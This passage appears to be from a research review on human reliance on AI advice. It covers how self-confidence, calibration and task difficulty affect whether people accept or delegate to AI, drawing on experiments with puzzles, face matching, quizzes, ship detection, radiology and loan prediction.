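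In Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment, unlike in the chess study, reliance was related to trust and not to self-confidence. Chong's claim therefore does not hold for advice in general. Whether trust or self-confidence matters more appears to depend on the task, the kind of advice and what people know when they decide.

### Confidence in a particular answer

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve up to 16 visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

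The student's answer and the AI's differed in 206 of the trials analysed. Students took the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1, and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adoption by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Starting from 81.8% and applying this odds ratio four times gives about 34%, close to the observed 35.9%.

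The sample was small, and the percentages at either end of the scale are based on only some of the 206 decisions. Cohen and colleagues also chose this analysis after collecting the data. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but another sample could give quite different percentages.

Such a fall need not be a sign of bias. Let p be the probability that a student's own answer is right and q the probability that the AI's is right, and suppose that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, at most one of them can be right:

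- The chance that the student is right and the AI wrong is p × (1 − q).
- The chance that the AI is right and the student wrong is q × (1 − p).

A student should switch to the AI's answer when it is more likely to be right than their own. If the AI is right 76% of the time, a student whose answer has a 90% chance of being right should keep it, and a student whose answer has a 20% chance should switch. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed this comparison between a person's reliability and an aid's, and here it is applied to one answer at a time. People who make the comparison well will adopt less advice when they are confident.

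Relying less on AI advice when confident helps only if confident answers are more likely to be right. Cohen's students gave an average confidence rating of 3.66 out of 5, although they solved only 37% of the puzzles alone. These ratings are not probabilities of being right, so the figures do not prove overconfidence. But when students saw an explanation of the AI's answer, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

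The students probably relied on the AI too little overall. They reached about 50% accuracy after seeing its answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two AI systems used, solved 10 of the 16 puzzles. This does not show that the confident students were the ones who relied on it too little. Cohen and colleagues point out that resisting advice helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right.

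### Keeping confidence apart from ability

People who are good at a task have good reason to reject more advice, and they may also be more confident. Researchers who measure only confidence can therefore mistake sound judgement for stubbornness, while measuring only ability doesn't show what people believed about themselves.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated facial recognition system, which they were told in advance was right 95% of the time. The system's decision appeared beside the photographs, so participants did not give their own answer before seeing it. Before using the system, they rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own face matching from 0 to 10.

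People's average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the system, and would have reached 95% if they had accepted all its decisions. Carragher and colleagues expressed each person's gain as a share of the errors they had made alone, to avoid understating the gains of people who were already good at the task. The gain correlated at .18 with trust and at −.17 with self-confidence. Trust minus self-confidence predicted the gain better than either rating alone, with a correlation of .32, but most of the variation between people had other causes.

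In this experiment, the less trusting and more self-confident people were not better at the task, so skill did not justify their caution. Self-confidence was not significantly related to how accurately people matched faces alone (a correlation of .09). The 25 people who thought they were better than the system were about as accurate as everyone else at the start. Their median gain was 22% of the possible improvement, compared with 60% among those who thought the system was better.

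After the first 40 pairs, the participants as a group underestimated their accuracy, guessing that they had been right 64% of the time when the actual figure was 82%. Even so, they could lose accuracy by overruling a system that was better than they were. A later section covers the harm of overestimating one's ability.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. The players had an average of about three years' experience in competitive quizzes and formed nine teams. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer before it saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The players then decided on a final answer.

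The teams studied by Gor and colleagues used the AI advice well. Their own first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI answer was right 59% of the time, but their final answers were right 82% of the time. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

Team 8, which was strong at answering questions, under-relied on the AI, while Team 4, which was weak, over-relied on it. Teams in the middle struck the best balance. Gor and colleagues suggest that expertise makes teams overconfident in their first answers. But these results don't show that Team 8 was too confident or Team 4 not confident enough, because "strong" and "weak" here describe how often teams were right, not how confident they felt. A strong team also has fewer wrong answers for an AI to correct, so a few missed corrections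 can make its rate of under-reliance look high. Nine teams are also too few to establish a general rule.

The teams' behavior when unsure is clearer evidence about confidence. About half the time, players had no answer or little confidence in one, and they then took an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Teams rejected both AI answers for only 7.7% of their final answers, and were more likely to do so when highly confident.

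Teams were least likely to give up a wrong answer when one of the two AI systems agreed with it. Under-reliance then rose to 64.5%, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A more charitable explanation is that the teams were going with the majority, since only one AI disagreed with them. That is often a reasonable choice, and the players could not know at the time that it was a mistake in these cases.

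### Does confidence cause people to reject advice?

None of the main experiments above randomly assigned people to higher or lower confidence. Chong and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues varied the kind of explanation. Carragher and colleagues measured self-reported trust and confidence, and Gor and colleagues observed a competition. In a second study of 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned who received advice, which can show how advice affects confidence but not how confidence affects the use of advice.

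Puzzle difficulty could produce much of the correlation between confidence and rejecting the AI's advice. When a puzzle is easy, a person is likely to feel sure of their answer and can also see that the AI's differing answer is wrong. They would then reject the advice because they see the error, rather than because they feel confident. Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether each answer was correct, but that doesn't fully control for difficulty, since a person can answer correctly by luck or because the solution was obvious.

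The timing of the confidence rating can reverse the result. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students rated their confidence in their final decisions after receiving help from AI. Those who relied more on the AI were more confident, with a correlation of .36. These students were rating answers that already included the AI's contribution, so the result does not contradict the earlier findings. To find out whether confidence reduces reliance, researchers need to measure confidence before the advice appears.

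Even a rating made beforehand may reflect earlier advice if the person has worked with the AI for some time. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) notes that when people make decisions in groups, their confidence levels tend to converge and stay similar afterwards. It raises the possibility that users' self-confidence similarly moves towards the confidence an AI expresses.

Deliberately changing people's confidence is difficult. The feedback in Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment might have done so, but when people worked without the alarm, their average confidence did not differ significantly with feedback (3.45) and without feedback (3.40). Because the feedback did not significantly change self-confidence, its effects cannot show what such a change would do.

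In a visual perception experiment reported in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, people chose which of two displays of moving dots had a direction nearer to vertical and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer of a partner, described as either a human or a machine, and could change their own. Confidence was a better predictor of these changes than the difficulty of the task or the accuracy of the first answer.

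PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, an account of an experiment with the same design, adds that the researchers varied how consistently the dots moved. Consistency is known to affect confidence without affecting performance. If people were just as accurate but changed their answers less often when the dots moved more consistently, that would be good evidence that confidence itself makes people resist advice. The finding about changes of mind is based on the confidence people reported, which could have differed for other reasons.

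## How does self-efficacy vary across tasks and situations?

People feel less able to do a task when it gets noticeably harder, but their confidence often falls less than their performance. As a result, the same person can underrate themselves on an easy task and hand it to a machine that does it worse, but overrate themselves on a hard task and refuse a machine that does it better. Time pressure, fatigue and the beliefs people bring to a task also affect whether they use the machine.

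### Traits, situations and learning

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and divided the influences on trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, an article about power-grid operators, defines dispositional trust as a person's tendency to trust automation regardless of the system or setting, and situational trust as trust that depends on the current circumstances. It defines learned trust as a person's evaluation of a particular system, based on past experience and the current interaction. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, list age and culture among the influences on dispositional trust, and the type of task among those on situational trust.

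The scheme's division of trust in machines also works for self-efficacy. Some people are confident about most things they try, which is a stable trait. A pilot's belief that they can land by hand may be strong in clear weather and weak in fog, which is an effect of the situation. The pilot also learns from each landing, and this keeps changing the belief. Manual self-efficacy is mainly situational, because it is a belief about a particular task under particular conditions. Beliefs that are more general, in Bandura's sense, are more like traits.

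A pilot who trusts the autopilot equally in all weather may still use it in fog but not in sunshine if they feel less able to fly manually in fog. A questionnaire that measured only the pilot's trust in the autopilot, or only their general self-confidence, would not predict this difference.

### Finding a hostile ship

Patton used the same computer game in two experiments to study how difficulty affects the use of an aid. Each time players moved their ship one step, the other ships moved too. One of the others was hostile. It either hunted the player, by taking whichever step brought it closest, or shadowed the player, by copying their moves. The harmless ships patrolled in rectangles or headed for the player's starting point. After 6 to 35 moves, the player had to identify the hostile ship and say what it was doing. The aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow, or in red when its confidence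 was at least 75%.

In the earlier experiment, 50 people played with 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. They were right 26% of the time alone and 43% of the time with the aid. In the last eight trials, they could choose whether to switch the aid on. Their use of it did not differ significantly across the four levels of difficulty. A separate comparison of the two extremes did find a difference, with people using the aid in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% with 20. This is weak evidence because the overall test found no significant difference.

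The aid also got worse as the number of ships rose. By the end of a trial, it was outlining the hostile ship 89% of the time with five ships but only 62% with 20. If people did use it more with 20 ships, they used it more when it was less accurate, perhaps because they felt their own play had suffered more. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because Patton asked about self-confidence only once, at the end.

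In the later experiment, Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after each block of trials in which people could choose the aid. Of the 86 usable participants, one group made these choices with 2 ships and with 15, and the other with 28 ships and with 15.

| Number of ships | Correct answers | Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | Use of the aid when optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.37 | 45% |
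| 15 | 56% | 4.06 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.29 | 83% |

The accuracy figures combine trials with and without the aid. In the group that chose with 2 and 15 ships, average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, a large drop. In the group that chose with 15 and 28 ships, the averages were 2.17 and 2.31, which was not a significant difference. The dissertation is inconsistent about which of these averages belongs to which number of ships. Use of the aid followed the same pattern, rising steeply between 2 and 15 ships and hardly at all between 15 and 28.

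Trust was almost the same with 2 ships (3.20) as with 15 (3.21), but trust minus self-confidence rose from −0.11 to 0.78, almost entirely because people became less confident in themselves. Measuring trust alone would not have explained the jump in use.

When the number of ships increased from 15 to 28, accuracy fell significantly and people rated the task as slightly harder, but they were no less confident that they could do it. Their trust in the aid rose slightly, from 3.34 to 3.49, even though the same aid had been less accurate with more ships in the earlier experiment.

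Patton wanted to separate how hard the task seemed from how hard it was, and expected 15 ships to seem harder to people who had just played with 2 than to people who had just played with 28. The two groups instead gave 15 ships similar difficulty ratings, 3.97 and 4.15. The experiment therefore shows what people did as the task became harder, but not whether they were reacting to the actual difficulty or to their impression of it.

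### How much self-confidence explains

Across all the trials in which people had a choice, use of the aid correlated at .12 with trust, −.28 with self-confidence and .32 with the difference between them. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounts for about 1% of the variation in use, self-confidence for about 8% and the difference for about 10%. With only two ships, the correlation between the difference and use was too small to distinguish from zero.

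Patton also asked people directly whether they or the automation was better at the task, to avoid the statistical problems of subtracting one rating from another. Their combined answers correlated with use at .24, which made them a slightly weaker predictor than the subtracted ratings.

Patton then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of switching on the aid when the others stay the same. A coefficient of b means a one-unit increase in the factor multiplies the odds by e^b.

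| Factors in the model | Self-confidence | Trust | Number of ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, self-confidence, perceived workload and perceived difficulty | −0.53 | 0.39 | Not included |
| The same factors and the number of ships | −0.45 | Not significant | 0.06 |
| Self-confidence and the number of ships only | −0.36 | Not included | 0.06 |

Before Patton added the number of ships to the model, each extra point of self-confidence lowered the odds of using the aid by about 41%, and each extra point of trust raised them by about 48%. Once the number of ships was included, trust no longer had a significant effect, but self-confidence still mattered. Perceived workload and difficulty had no significant effect in either model.

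In the model with only self-confidence and the number of ships, lower self-confidence accounts for less of the extra use than the added ships do, even though self-confidence and use followed matching patterns. Self-confidence fell by 0.88 points between 2 and 15 ships, which would multiply the odds of using the aid by about 1.4 (e^(0.36 × 0.88)). The 13 extra ships would multiply them by about 2.2 (e^(0.06 × 13)), even if self-confidence had not changed. These figures are rough because the model assumes that every extra ship has the same effect, whereas use rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

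Some of the unexplained variation probably has little to do with ability. Patton points out that drivers may switch on automation to eat breakfast on the way to work, not because they doubt their driving. The players in the ship game had no other use for any effort they saved. Self-confidence may matter less when automation frees people to do something they would rather do.

### The hard-easy effect

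People tend to overestimate their own performance most on hard tasks, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Patton cites several studies of it, including Moore and Healy (2008). The effect can arise simply because people's estimates vary less than their performance does. They notice that a task is harder but do not lower their estimate enough.

In a hypothetical example, a person knows exactly how accurate an aid is and uses it whenever they think it is more accurate than they are:

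| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Person's actual accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Person's estimate of their accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Aid's accuracy | 85% | 50% |
| Person's choice | Use the aid | Work alone |
| Better choice | Work alone | Use the aid |

This person over-relies on the aid for the easy task and under-relies on it for the hard one, even though they apply the same rule to both and judge the aid accurately. Using the aid on the easy task lowers their accuracy by 5 percentage points, and refusing it on the hard task lowers it by 10. The hard-easy effect therefore predicts that people will under-rely on aids where they most need help.

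The prediction also depends on what people believe about the aid. If the person in the example also overestimated the aid by 20 points on the hard task, they would think it was right 70% of the time and would correctly use it. Overconfidence leads to under-reliance only when people overrate themselves more than they overrate the aid, and by enough to change their choice.

Several findings fit the idea that people adjust their estimates too little. Carragher's participants judged faces well but underestimated their own accuracy. In Patton's warehouse experiment, a harder matching task made people worse at dispatching trucks but changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the aid. Patton also cites a 2009 study by Horrey and colleagues in which drivers performed significantly worse while doing a second task but rated it no harder than driving alone.

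In the ship experiments, participants used the aid much more with 15 ships than with 2, which does not fit a simple version of the prediction, that people use an aid less as a task gets harder. The result is still compatible with the hard-easy effect, because self-confidence can fall enough to increase use of the aid and still be too high. To show under-reliance, researchers need to know how well people perform with and without the aid.

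The earlier ship experiment provides some of that evidence. Players were right 47% of the time when they switched the aid on and 19% when they left it off. Yet those who had played badly alone were no more likely to use it, with a correlation of .007 between unaided accuracy and use. Use was also not significantly related to how much the aid had improved a player's accuracy. Players may have been overconfident, or they may not have realised how much the aid was helping because they learned only whether their final answer was right.

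In the studies Patton reviews, people generally depend more on an aid that is always present as the task becomes harder. In a 2010 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, telling people that a trial would be difficult made them agree with an automated system more often, whether or not the trial was difficult. People may therefore be willing to accept help with hard tasks but slow to recognise which tasks are hard.

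### Faults that need a quick response

Self-confidence and trust in automation seem to respond to different things. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), in *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks*, studied how people handled urgent faults in a simulated plant. Patton reports that the automation's reliability affected people's trust in it but not their self-confidence. The later ship experiment changed the task instead of the automation, and increasing the number of ships from 2 to 15 lowered self-confidence but left trust unchanged.

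If this separation holds generally, improving an aid will not persuade everyone to use it. An operator who rates their own manual control at 9 out of 10 has little reason to switch when their trust in the automation rises from 5 to 7. The same operator may switch to the automation during a fault that makes manual control harder, even if the automation has not improved.

But the two beliefs are not completely independent. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) found in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that trust fell when the automation made mistakes, and when it was right but people disagreed with it. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer can therefore lose trust in a machine that is working properly. The chess players Chong and colleagues studied made the opposite mistake by blaming themselves for the AI's bad suggestions.

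In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability.

In urgent situations, accurate self-efficacy is not enough. Inagaki (2001) argues in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis* that people should not always have the final say, based on the plant experiment and a mathematical study of aircraft take-offs. In both cases, safety required automation that could act without a person's approval. At the lowest level of automation that met this requirement, the computer proposes an action and carries it out unless the person stops it within a set time.

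If an engine fails on the runway during take-off, the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, decide whether to abort and, if so, start slowing down. Above a certain speed, the rule is to continue the take-off. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a model that weighs the losses from wrong and late decisions. According to this model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below that speed, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

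Self-efficacy is specific to conditions as well as to tasks. A pilot may be right to feel able to make a decision when given time, but still be unable to make it in two seconds. A self-efficacy rating given in a quiet moment may therefore not describe what someone can do in an emergency.

People under strain may also fail to use automation for reasons other than confidence. Inagaki quotes Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, as arguing that people have the least attention to spare for operating an aid when they need it most. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993 that people who had become tired while doing several tasks at once were less likely to switch on automation, even when the situation called for it. An observer could mistake this for overconfidence, but they may have left the automation off because switching it on was an extra task.

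### From general beliefs to single cases

People have beliefs about both their overall ability at a task and their ability to handle a particular case. A radiologist may think they are good at reading scans but doubt that they can read a certain blurred one. To decide when to use an AI, the radiologist has to judge both their own ability and the AI's on each case.

Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, studied how general beliefs turn into judgements about single cases. They gave 240 people an income classification task. Participants chose whether to classify each case themselves or delegate it to an AI. They rated their own ability and the AI's in general before starting, then for particular cases during the task.

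Some participants saw how the characteristics used for classification were distributed in the data. Others saw how well the AI performed across those characteristics. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

General beliefs, especially beliefs about oneself, continued to influence judgements about single cases even among people who had the extra information. Spitzer and Holstein describe these general beliefs as anchors, starting points from which people do not move far enough. Someone who is good at a task should expect to do well on most cases, so the link alone does not prove a bias. Relying on general beliefs becomes a problem when people fail to notice the exceptions.

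Beliefs about the AI were less stable. Participants rated it more highly on particular cases than they had in general, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". Information about the AI's performance removed this tendency. The optimism is relative to participants' own earlier opinion, not to the AI's accuracy, so they did not necessarily overestimate it, and some may have started out too pessimistic.

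Whether people kept a case or delegated it to the AI depended partly on the gap between their general and case-by-case ratings. For example, someone who rates their ability at 5 out of 10 in general but 8 for a particular case has a reason to keep that case. Information about the data or about the AI strengthened the link between such gaps and keeping control. Either kind of information, or both together, also strengthened the link between gaps in ratings of the AI and delegating to it.

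These gaps had a weaker effect on how well the person and the AI did together. Delegating a case helps only if the AI is more likely than the person to get it right. People may be wrong when they feel that the AI is unusually good at a case, and even when they are right, delegating doesn't help if they would have done better themselves.

When people delegate some cases to an AI, overall accuracy depends on which cases they choose. Suppose that on half of the cases the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, while on the other half the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 60%. Working alone, the person would be right 72.5% of the time and the AI 75%. Delegating a random half of the cases gives 73.75%. Delegating only the cases where the AI is better gives 82.5%, and delegating only those where it is worse gives 65%. Information that makes people act more readily on their impressions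 could push them towards either of these last two results, depending on whether those impressions are right.

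## What does misjudging one's own ability cost?

Misjudging one's own ability lowers accuracy only when it leads to the wrong choice between working alone and using the machine. Many misjudgments are therefore harmless, but others lower accuracy by 10 or 20 percentage points. With today's AI systems, overestimating one's ability is usually the more harmful mistake, because the AI is often better than most of the people using it.

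### When a false belief changes the choice

Suppose a person can either answer a question alone or take an AI's answer, and only accuracy matters. Let p be the person's true accuracy, b the accuracy they believe they have, and q the AI's accuracy, which they know. They would get the most answers right by using the AI whenever q is greater than p. But they don't know p, so they use the AI whenever q is greater than b. The two rules lead to different choices only when q lies between p and b:

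loss = |q − p| if q lies between p and b, and 0 otherwise

People's beliefs about their own ability determine whether they lose accuracy, but the size of any loss is the gap between their actual accuracy and the AI's. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 65% of the time but believes it is 85% will work alone and lose 15 percentage points. Someone who is right 90% of the time but believes it is 70% will use the AI and lose 10 points. Someone who is right 65% of the time but believes it is 75% is also overconfident, but will still use the AI and lose nothing.

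The loss for each of these people changes with the quality of the AI:

| True accuracy | Believed accuracy | Loss with a 72% AI | With an 80% AI | With an 84% AI | With a 92% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85% | 7 points | 15 points | 19 points | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | 18 points | 10 points | 6 points | 0 |
| 65% | 75% | 7 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the AI's accuracy improves from 72% to 84%, the first person loses more by being overconfident and the second loses less by being underconfident. The first person's loss stops growing once the AI is more accurate than they believe themselves to be, because they then start using it. Someone who believed they were right 99% of the time would keep refusing almost any AI and lose more with each improvement. The second person loses nothing with the 92% AI because it really is more accurate than they are.

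People can also misjudge the AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker using an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who thinks it succeeds 70% of the time may delegate too much, and one who thinks it succeeds 60% of the time does more by hand. Overrating the AI can also offset the effect of overrating oneself.

Some people make the right comparison and still don't act on it. For example, Carragher's participants underestimated their own face matching ability as a group, but still sometimes overruled a more accurate system. The formula calculates how much accuracy someone who follows the rule loses because of a false belief, but people can lose accuracy in other ways.

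### Judging age from photographs

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people who know their own ability gain more from AI. Their working paper was published in *Management Science* in 2026. They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces, half of people over 21 and half of people under 21. For each photograph, participants used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. Reporting their beliefs honestly gave them the best chance of winning a bonus. They received no feedback during the task.

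The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate beside half of the photographs, while the other 239 always worked alone. They told the first group that the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

They measured each person's ability and calibration on the 80 photographs that everyone judged without the AI, treating any probability above 50% as an answer of "over 21":

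- Ability is the share of these answers that were right.
- Confidence is the average probability the person gave to the answer they chose. A 30% probability that someone is over 21 counts as 70% confidence that they are under 21.
- Calibration is the gap between confidence and ability, with a minus sign so that higher scores are better. Someone with 75% confidence and 65% accuracy scores −10, and a perfect score is 0.

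Averaging participants' confidence in single answers is an indirect measure of manual self-efficacy, because it doesn't involve asking them how good they think they are at the task. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and 79.5% of participants were overconfident.

People without the AI were right about 65.5% of the time, and having it raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Less able people gained more, as did better calibrated people of the same ability. The regression coefficients imply the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

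| Ability | Calibration | Gain from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 9.7 points |
| Low | Poor | 7.0 points |
| High | Good | 5.4 points |
| High | Poor | 2.7 points |

The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, so by the simple rule almost everyone should have followed it. Yet 68% of those who had it did worse than they would have by copying all its answers. When the AI was right, people gained 2.5 points less from it for each standard deviation of overconfidence. When it was wrong, more confident people seemed to resist its mistakes better, by 1.9 points, but Caplin and colleagues had too few such cases to be sure. They also had too few underconfident people to test separately, so their experiment provides little evidence about the harm from underconfidence.

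Participants could move the slider part of the way towards the AI's estimate, so a small error in judging their own ability could slightly reduce their accuracy without changing whether they thought they or the AI was more accurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, supports this explanation of why calibration helps, because its participants gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

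Caplin and colleagues calculate an overconfident person's calibration as accuracy minus confidence, so among equally accurate overconfident people, the better calibrated are the less confident. Accurate self-knowledge may have helped them, but when an AI is better than almost everyone, low confidence helps whether or not it is accurate. An experiment with an AI that many users could beat would distinguish between these explanations, because underconfident people should then lose accuracy by following it too often.

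### Calibration and inequality

In the same experiment, the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Caplin and colleagues measured this gap as the difference in predicted accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. They used their regression model to estimate what the gap would be if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy.

| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
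|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

The AI reduced the gap by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if people had judged their own ability perfectly. Correcting people's beliefs about their ability makes almost no difference when they work alone, because they have no choice for those beliefs to affect. It matters with the AI because the least able people, who had the most to gain, also tended to misjudge their ability the most.

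The 61% figure comes from a simulation. The researchers assigned the AI at random but did not assign calibration, so well-calibrated people may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. Differences in reasoning ability do not seem to explain the result, since the benefit of calibration hardly changed when the model included scores on a short reasoning test. The simulation also assumes that people who became better calibrated would gain as much as those who were already well calibrated.

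### Radiologists

Guessing ages requires no training, and experts might know their limits better. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the photograph study, looked for the same pattern among radiologists. The data were public and came from an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists in that experiment read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and gave a probability for each possible finding, such as a collapsed lung.

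Martin's main analysis covers 227 radiologists. A second covers only the 68 who assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, which makes the comparison cleaner. In both, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with a panel of five experts. Average accuracy in the main analysis was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

| Sample | Change in gain for one standard deviation higher ability | Change in gain for one standard deviation better calibration |
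|---|---|---|
| 227 radiologists | −0.69 points | +0.49 points |
| 68 radiologists | −0.57 points | +0.52 points |

As with the photographs, less able radiologists gained more from the AI, and among radiologists of similar ability, the better calibrated gained more. The average gain was 0.52 percentage points. A radiologist one standard deviation above average in calibration would gain about half a point more, or nearly twice as much.

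Calibration predicted nothing when Martin left ability out of the model, probably because the more accurate radiologists tended to be better calibrated but had less to gain, so the two effects cancelled out. Studies that measure only how well users know their own ability, and not the ability itself, could therefore miss the value of knowing it.

This result is less certain than the one for photographs. The estimated effect of calibration was positive in all of Martin's main checks, but several of the estimates were not statistically significant. These included the estimate for the 159 radiologists who saw different patients with and without the AI (p = .17) and one from a check that measured calibration differently (p = .24). Martin did not preregister the analysis, and it shows an association, not the effect of improving anyone's calibration.

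Radiologists also made mistakes unrelated to how they judged themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. But a faint shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so agreement between them should raise the radiologist's confidence less than agreement between two unrelated sources would.

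### Knowing which cases one is weak on

People who know exactly how accurate they are on average can still misjudge when to rely on an AI in individual cases. If they know only the averages, their best strategy is to leave every case to whichever is more accurate overall, themselves or the AI. To do better than either alone, they also need to know which cases they handle better than the AI does.

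*Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper about how explanations of an AI affect people's self-knowledge, calls this knowledge of particular cases "resolution". Resolution is the degree to which someone's confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong. Someone who gets 70% of cases right and is 70% confident about every case has good calibration but no resolution.

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) measured how much poor choices of this kind hurt performance. They asked 449 people to choose the right label from ten options for each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Some worked alone. Others knew the AI's overall accuracy and could give it any photograph, but could not see its answer first. In a third arrangement, the AI gave people the photographs it was least certain about.

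| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People choosing what to give the AI | 74.0% |
| AI choosing what to give people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

People who could delegate photographs to an AI did not label them significantly better than people who worked alone, and would have done better by delegating every photograph. They delegated easy photographs less often than moderately easy ones. But among the photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, they were no more likely to delegate the harder ones.

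In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate how certain they were about each photograph on a scale from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate every photograph rated below 4 to the AI. That group delegated 34% of photographs, compared with 13% without the advice. Its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 74.8% without the advice, a difference that chance could explain. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people were willing to use the AI but did not know what they were good at.

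That conclusion is a little too strong, because people's certainty was a useful guide to whether a particular answer was right, even though it did not show which of the hard photographs were hardest for people in general. When people without the advice kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. Delegating also helps less if the AI struggles with the same cases. In the photograph study by Caplin and colleagues, people working alone were right 70% of the time where the AI was right, but 53% where it was wrong.

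People who are good at a task can still lack this self-knowledge. Gor and colleagues found that quiz teams' skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using the AI. Professionals can also have very little resolution. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment in which 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. In an earlier test, people had correctly predicted the outcome of 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones. The professionals' confidence averaged 69.8% for the easier loans and 67.5% for the harder ones, a difference of only 2.3 points.

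Some of the professionals had first seen an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. Compared with those who hadn't, they were 3.6 points less confident on the easier loans and 6.5 points less confident on the harder ones, so their confidence distinguished the two slightly better. They delegated 59.1% of loans, compared with 53.5%, and their overall accuracy, counting the AI's predictions for delegated loans, was 66.0%, compared with 63.2%.

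A similar experiment with 149 German estate agents had larger effects. The agents predicted the asking prices of apartments, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. Agents who had seen no explanation expected to get 54.2% right but got 10.8% right. Those who had seen one expected to get 43.7% right, and they delegated 54% of apartments to the AI, compared with 41% for those who had not. Their own accuracy and their opinion of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly. The average error, including the AI's errors on delegated apartments, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

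In these two experiments, unlike in most studies of confidence and advice, the researchers chose at random who saw the explanation. Seeing it lowered people's confidence in themselves without significantly changing their confidence in the AI. This is good evidence that overconfidence itself makes people delegate too little, although an explanation could also affect delegation in other ways. The estate agents were still far from choosing well, since the AI's average error was about €114,000 when it predicted every price.

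### Logic questions and a tutorial

In an earlier study, *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. They gave 249 people logic questions, each with a short argument and four possible answers. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After the first set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by whether the estimate was too low, correct or too high.

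| First set of six questions | Estimate too low | Estimate correct | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Took the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

In a study by He and colleagues, the people who overestimated their scores followed the AI least, and would have got 67% right by always following it. The researchers concluded that overestimating oneself leads to relying too little on AI.

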